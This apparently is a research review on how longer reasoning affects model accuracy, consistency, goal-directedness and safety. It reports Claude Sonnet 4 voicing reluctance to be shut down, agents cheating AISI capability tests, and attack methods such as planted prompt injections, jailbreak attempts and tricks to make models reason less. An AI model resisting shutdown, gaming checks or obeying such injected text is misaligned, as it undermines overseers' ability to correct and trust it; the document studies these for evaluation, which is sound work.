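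The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In one, the prompt requested a certain amount, from none to thousands of tokens. In the other, each model chose its own length, and the researchers ranked five answers to each question from shortest to longest. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the counting questions fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% in both cases. With five distracting sentences in the question, DeepSeek R1 got 70% right in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest, but its accuracy showed no such drop when the prompt set the length.

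Gema and colleagues describe five kinds of failure. Claude models paid more attention to irrelevant details as they reasoned longer. OpenAI's o-series models mostly ignored such details but overreacted to familiar framings. One question describes a room in which there is a 50.7% chance that at least two people share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models tended to treat this as the birthday paradox and look for a complex solution. o3 did better when extra distractors made the paradox harder to recognize.

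Models also moved away from sensible assumptions. When Opus 4 predicted students' grades from their habits, longer reasoning led it to rely less on study hours, which had a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades, and more on sleep and stress. Showing it other students with their real grades largely corrected this. On logic puzzles with many clues, the models usually worked through the clues in order in their shortest answers, while in their longest they tried one hypothesis after another and doubted deductions they had already made. Accuracy on these puzzles fell with length when the models chose the length, but the results were mixed when the prompt set it.

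In many of the counting examples, the model considered the simple, correct answer, then discarded it and went back to the distractors. This is a failure of self-evaluation within a single chain of reasoning. But the researchers designed these tasks to expose such failures, and models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic problems even with long reasoning. The study is good evidence that extra reasoning can mislead a model, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

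### What a model writes about being switched off

The fifth failure concerns safety. One set of multiple-choice questions asks, for example, how the model feels about a plan to unplug it in favour of a better assistant. As Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning got longer, the share of answers in which it accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at about 71% for DeepSeek R1. Trends on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy.

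Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to dismiss the question. With a long reasoning budget, it often described a reluctance to stop, but also expressed uncertainty about whether this reluctance was real or simulated. A questionnaire answer is much weaker evidence of self-preservation than an action to avoid shutdown.

An average of 47% could come from a model that firmly objects to being turned off in about half the questions, or from one that wavers on nearly all of them. Only the first would suggest a stable preference. In a later study by several of the same researchers, Sonnet 4 switched between accepting and objecting in almost every sample of one question about disconnection. The researchers chose that question because the answers varied, so it isn't typical, but it shows why we can't tell from a model's average answer whether it has a consistent aim.

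### Separating consistent errors from inconsistent ones

That later study, by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, splits the errors in a model's answers or actions into bias and variance, as Buvanesh and colleagues did for ranking errors. The main measure, error-incoherence, is

variance / (squared bias + variance).

It runs from 0, when a model makes the same errors every time, to 1, when its errors are entirely inconsistent.

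Suppose two models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy. Model A always gets the same 10 questions wrong. All its error is bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. Model B gets each question wrong in one attempt out of ten. Its squared bias on each question is 0.1², or 0.01, and its variance is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. A majority vote over many attempts would fix nearly all of model B's errors and none of model A's.

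Hägele and colleagues drew about 30 samples per task from Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, software issues and the safety questions about shutdown. For the software issues, they recorded which unit tests each attempt passed. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on the tasks where models reasoned longer or took more actions.

Those questions were also harder, so the researchers split the attempts at each question or software task into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but the longer half was much more incoherent. Increasing the reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

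The critique *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that longer attempts could end in more varied answers because of how the questions work, not because of the models. On many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support more. The budget experiment gives this explanation some support, because it is the comparison in which the researchers changed the length themselves, and the trend mostly reversed. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be more a sign that a model is struggling than a cause of erratic behaviour.

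### Does inconsistency make a powerful system safer?

Hägele and colleagues also found that larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, while on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, with a lot of noise. They separately trained small networks to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably over many steps.

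The researchers therefore predict that advanced AI will tend to fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents, and less by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. They still consider badly specified goals a serious problem, because a model trained well on the wrong objective would make consistent errors.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the forum writer RobertM objects that a share of error doesn't measure the error's size. On yes-or-no questions, a model that fails each question once in 1,000 attempts has an error-incoherence of 0.999, while one that always fails scores 0. An extremely capable system could therefore be almost entirely "incoherent" and still achieve its goal 999 times out of 1,000. RobertM also points out that a small network's bias in the optimizer experiment comes from a lack of ability, so that bias can't represent pursuit of a wrong goal.

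These objections seem right to me as applied to superintelligence. In a reply to the post, one of the paper's co-authors agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and accepted that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. The finding about reasoning length still holds as a correlation.

Search also changes which errors remain. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and bias stayed the same. If a model's error is half bias and half variance, averaging eight answers leaves 56% of the original error, and about nine-tenths of what remains is bias. A model that looks erratic in single attempts can therefore become quite consistent, even in its mistakes, inside a program that combines many attempts. This fits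 the earlier finding that repeated judging steadied a model's rankings while their bias levelled off. Averaging is harder for an agent acting in the world, because it often can't undo one attempt before making another.

### Measuring goal-directedness directly

Goal-directedness is different from accuracy and consistency. A model can fail because it lacks a skill, or because it has the skill and doesn't use it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its capabilities toward a given goal. Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four tasks that require several skills together, and found that most models were not fully goal-directed.

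Conditioning on capability means measuring a model's shortfall against what its own skills would allow. Suppose a model's separate skills would let it complete 90% of a set of combined tasks, but it completes only 60%. Ordinary scoring would rank it above a weaker model that could complete at most 50% and does so. By this measure, the weaker model is more goal-directed because it makes full use of its skills. Of the six traits of agency discussed earlier, the measure is probably closest to coherence, since it concerns whether the whole system works toward one aim.

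A 2026 study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combines tests of an agent's behaviour with probes of its internal activations before and after it reasons. The agent coped well with changes to its environment that left the difficulty the same, and with tasks that required intermediate goals. Greater difficulty affected its behaviour, as did irrelevant cues that resembled goals. Sensitivity to such cues, which are similar to the distractors in the counting questions, fits poorly with a stable goal.

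Repeating either kind of test at several compute budgets would show more directly than accuracy can how test-time compute changes a model's behaviour. Extra compute would be making the model more goal-directed if the model used a larger fraction of its available skill as the budget grew, and only more capable if its skills improved but that fraction did not rise.

### Longer reasoning against attacks

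Longer reasoning made models more resistant to inputs written to mislead them. *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, a January 2025 OpenAI study by Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text, where an attacker could write anything that might make it answer 42. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained both the answer and planted instructions to output "COMPROMISED". The models had not been trained against these attacks. On most tasks with clear rules, attacks succeeded less often as reasoning grew, and in many cases their success rate fell almost to zero.

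Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. The researchers then tried the successful prompts at the other reasoning levels.

| Requested reasoning level | Average attempts needed for a success | Implied chance of success per attempt | Prompts from other levels that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 11.0 | 9.1% | 36% |
| Second | 16.8 | 6.0% | 30% |
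| Third | 15.6 | 6.4% | 21% |
| Fourth | 15.9 | 6.3% | 20% |
| Highest | 22.6 | 4.4% | 19% |

The implied chances assume that every attempt at a given level is equally likely to succeed. The fall from about 9% to 4% is useful, but on the same assumption an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once at the lowest level and a 90% chance at the highest.

Zaremba and colleagues name several exceptions. Longer reasoning helped little when the rules were vague, because an attacker could rephrase a harmful request until answering it no longer clearly broke a rule. Attackers could also get models, particularly o1-mini, to reason less. Some attacks worked better when the model reasoned a little than when it reasoned hardly at all, apparently because it needed some reasoning to carry out the attacker's instructions.

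A separate failure, which they call "nerd sniping", occurs when a model reasons for much longer than a task normally needs and gets stuck in unproductive loops. At every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases. Hägele and colleagues found a similar pattern with ordinary errors. In both studies, requesting more reasoning usually helped, but unusually long reasoning at a given setting was associated with worse behaviour. A monitor could therefore flag answers that take far more computation than the task normally needs.

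More recent gains in resistance have come at least partly from training. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the more robust refusals of its GPT-6 Astra model in *path to astra* (September 2026). Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber-related jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Other people's tricks and one's own mistakes

These results don't show that longer reasoning also protects a model from adversarial outputs in its own search. In the arithmetic test, the model is clearly told to ignore the marked text and can work out the right answer without it. Extra reasoning gives it more chances to notice the conflict. When a model judges its own wrong answer, there may be no conflict to notice. If it believes that the multiples of 15 need subtracting only once, it can recheck the counting problem at length and approve 47 every time.

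The source of the misleading text matters too. An attacker's prompt usually stays the same while the model reasons about it, so more compute strengthens only the defence. In self-scored search, more compute can also produce more candidates, which raises the chance of finding one that the judge overrates. Using the extra compute to check a fixed pool of candidates is closer to Zaremba and colleagues' experiment than using it to enlarge the pool.

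Their exception for vague rules is probably the best guide to self-evaluation on open-ended work. When the rules were vague, an attacking program that learned from its failures soon found requests that passed, however long the model reasoned. The researchers attribute this mainly to disagreement about what the rules prohibited, so the model had no clear standard to apply even when it reasoned longer. A model judging whether a research plan is "promising" has a similar problem, and it also writes the plans it judges.

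### When the environment reports what worked

An agent with a computer can often replace a judgment with an experiment. It runs a program or tries a login, and the result doesn't depend on how plausible the idea seemed. This makes a large difference over a long task. Suppose a task has 50 steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and it can retry a step once if it knows the step failed.

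| How the agent learns of a failed step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| It doesn't | 8% |
| Its own judgment catches half of failures | 26% |
| The environment reveals every failure | 88% |

The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the agent never redoes a correct step. Real environments fall between the last two rows, since a program can run without errors and still be wrong.

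In a December 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used such feedback to break into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The model formed hypotheses about the network and tested them. It still had to judge which ideas were worth trying, but a bad idea mostly just wasted time, because the model's expectations had no effect on whether an attack worked. An agent therefore need not judge finished work accurately to act capably over many hours. Weak self-evaluation on essays or trivia is no reason to expect weak performance on tasks where the environment shows whether an action worked.

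An agent can also exploit outside feedback by satisfying a check without doing the intended task. In July 2026, AISI reported on its blog that it had found cheating in all its tests of cyber capability. An independent check is much harder to fool than a model's self-evaluation, but someone still has to choose a check that measures the right thing.

### Is a shift toward inference good for safety?

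When OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared, Kidd (2025), in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, judged the shift weakly positive for safety, partly because the models were expensive to run. A familiar worry is that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same hardware to run hundreds of millions of copies of it. At its highest setting, o3 cost about $3,000 for a single hard puzzle, and at that price the sudden appearance of so many copies seemed much less likely. High running costs would also limit what thieves could do with a stolen model, although smaller models would be easier to steal.

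Another reason was that written reasoning lets people see more of how a model reaches its decisions, as long as, Kidd said, developers keep the reasoning in human language. He first expected reinforcement learning on the reasoning to reward good steps instead of good results, which he considered safer. He later withdrew this view in a note on the post and said more reinforcement learning of this kind would be bad news for safety.

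The argument from cost has held up less well. Kidd himself noted that inference was becoming about ten times cheaper each year, so a $3,000 job would cost $30 two years later. A reply to his post added that a developer can run an expensive search, remove the dead ends from the successful attempts, and train the next model on what remains. The new model would then get similar results with much less search, so the high cost would be temporary.

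For self-evaluation, that loop matters more than the price of test-time compute. If an attempt counts as successful when the model itself approves it, the loop has the same risks as training on approval, described earlier. Readable reasoning is then of limited help to an overseer, because the loop also favours reasoning that looks convincing to the model judging it.

### Reporting capability and safety as curves

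A model's test result now means little unless we know how much compute the model used. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Noam Brown argued that single-number benchmarks hide trends in both capability and safety. He proposed plotting performance against compute and updating companies' frameworks for preparing for dangerous capabilities to account for realistic heavy use. AISI has also found that raising the limit on an agent's compute changes its measured capability and how fast the best models appear to be improving.

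ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of results on a test that uses unfamiliar games, and a single score would leave out large differences between the sets and between reasoning settings. In one set, the model scored 35.2% with no reasoning, 17.5% at the low setting and 62.7% at the maximum. The maximum setting also had the lowest total cost, $26,098, so a reasoning setting is not a reliable measure of total spending. In the other set, every setting scored between 96.7% and 99.9%.

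Researchers need to measure how safety changes with test-time compute separately from capability, because unwanted behaviour doesn't always move in the same direction as capability. Longer reasoning made o1 harder to attack but made Sonnet 4 less willing to accept being turned off. Gema and colleagues therefore recommend testing models across the whole range of reasoning lengths.

Such tests should also include whatever selection the finished product uses. Suppose that the product uses best-of-128, that one output in 10,000 contains a harmful shortcut, and that the judge always ranks such an output first. A tester who reads one sample for each of 300 tasks has a 3% chance of seeing the shortcut. If the tester instead runs best-of-128 with the same model and tasks, and reads the output the judge picks for each task, the chance is 98%.

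### Advice for a general evaluator and for a narrow one

If a model's judgment stays accurate across tasks, even when the search uses it to choose among many candidates, more compute will keep making the system more capable. A test at a low budget would understate the danger, so testers should use the highest budget a determined user could realistically use, including many parallel attempts. They should also examine the scoring criterion closely, because the search will satisfy it well. If the criterion is finishing a project quickly, for example, they could check whether the agent still respects limits on spending or access that the scoring prompt doesn't mention.

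If the model's judgment is narrow, a developer can take two precautions. The first is to limit how many candidates the model chooses from. The developer can find that limit by testing the model on tasks whose answers are hidden from it, and increasing the number of candidates until accuracy stops rising, even if the model's own scores keep rising. The limit applies only to similar tasks. The second precaution is to check outcomes in a way the search hasn't optimized against, such as running the code or having a person verify a sample of the work. For open-ended work like the Epoch AI tasks, expert review may be the only such check, and its cost limits how much search a developer can safely use.

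Capping selection gives up much of the benefit of a good judge, and testing only at the highest budget can make a system with a flawed judge look harmless. In the earlier example where 1% of outputs fool the judge, best-of-N is right 83% of the time with 16 samples and 1% of the time with 512. If the task were dangerous, testing only at 512 samples would suggest that the system can't do it, even though a user drawing 16 samples would usually succeed.
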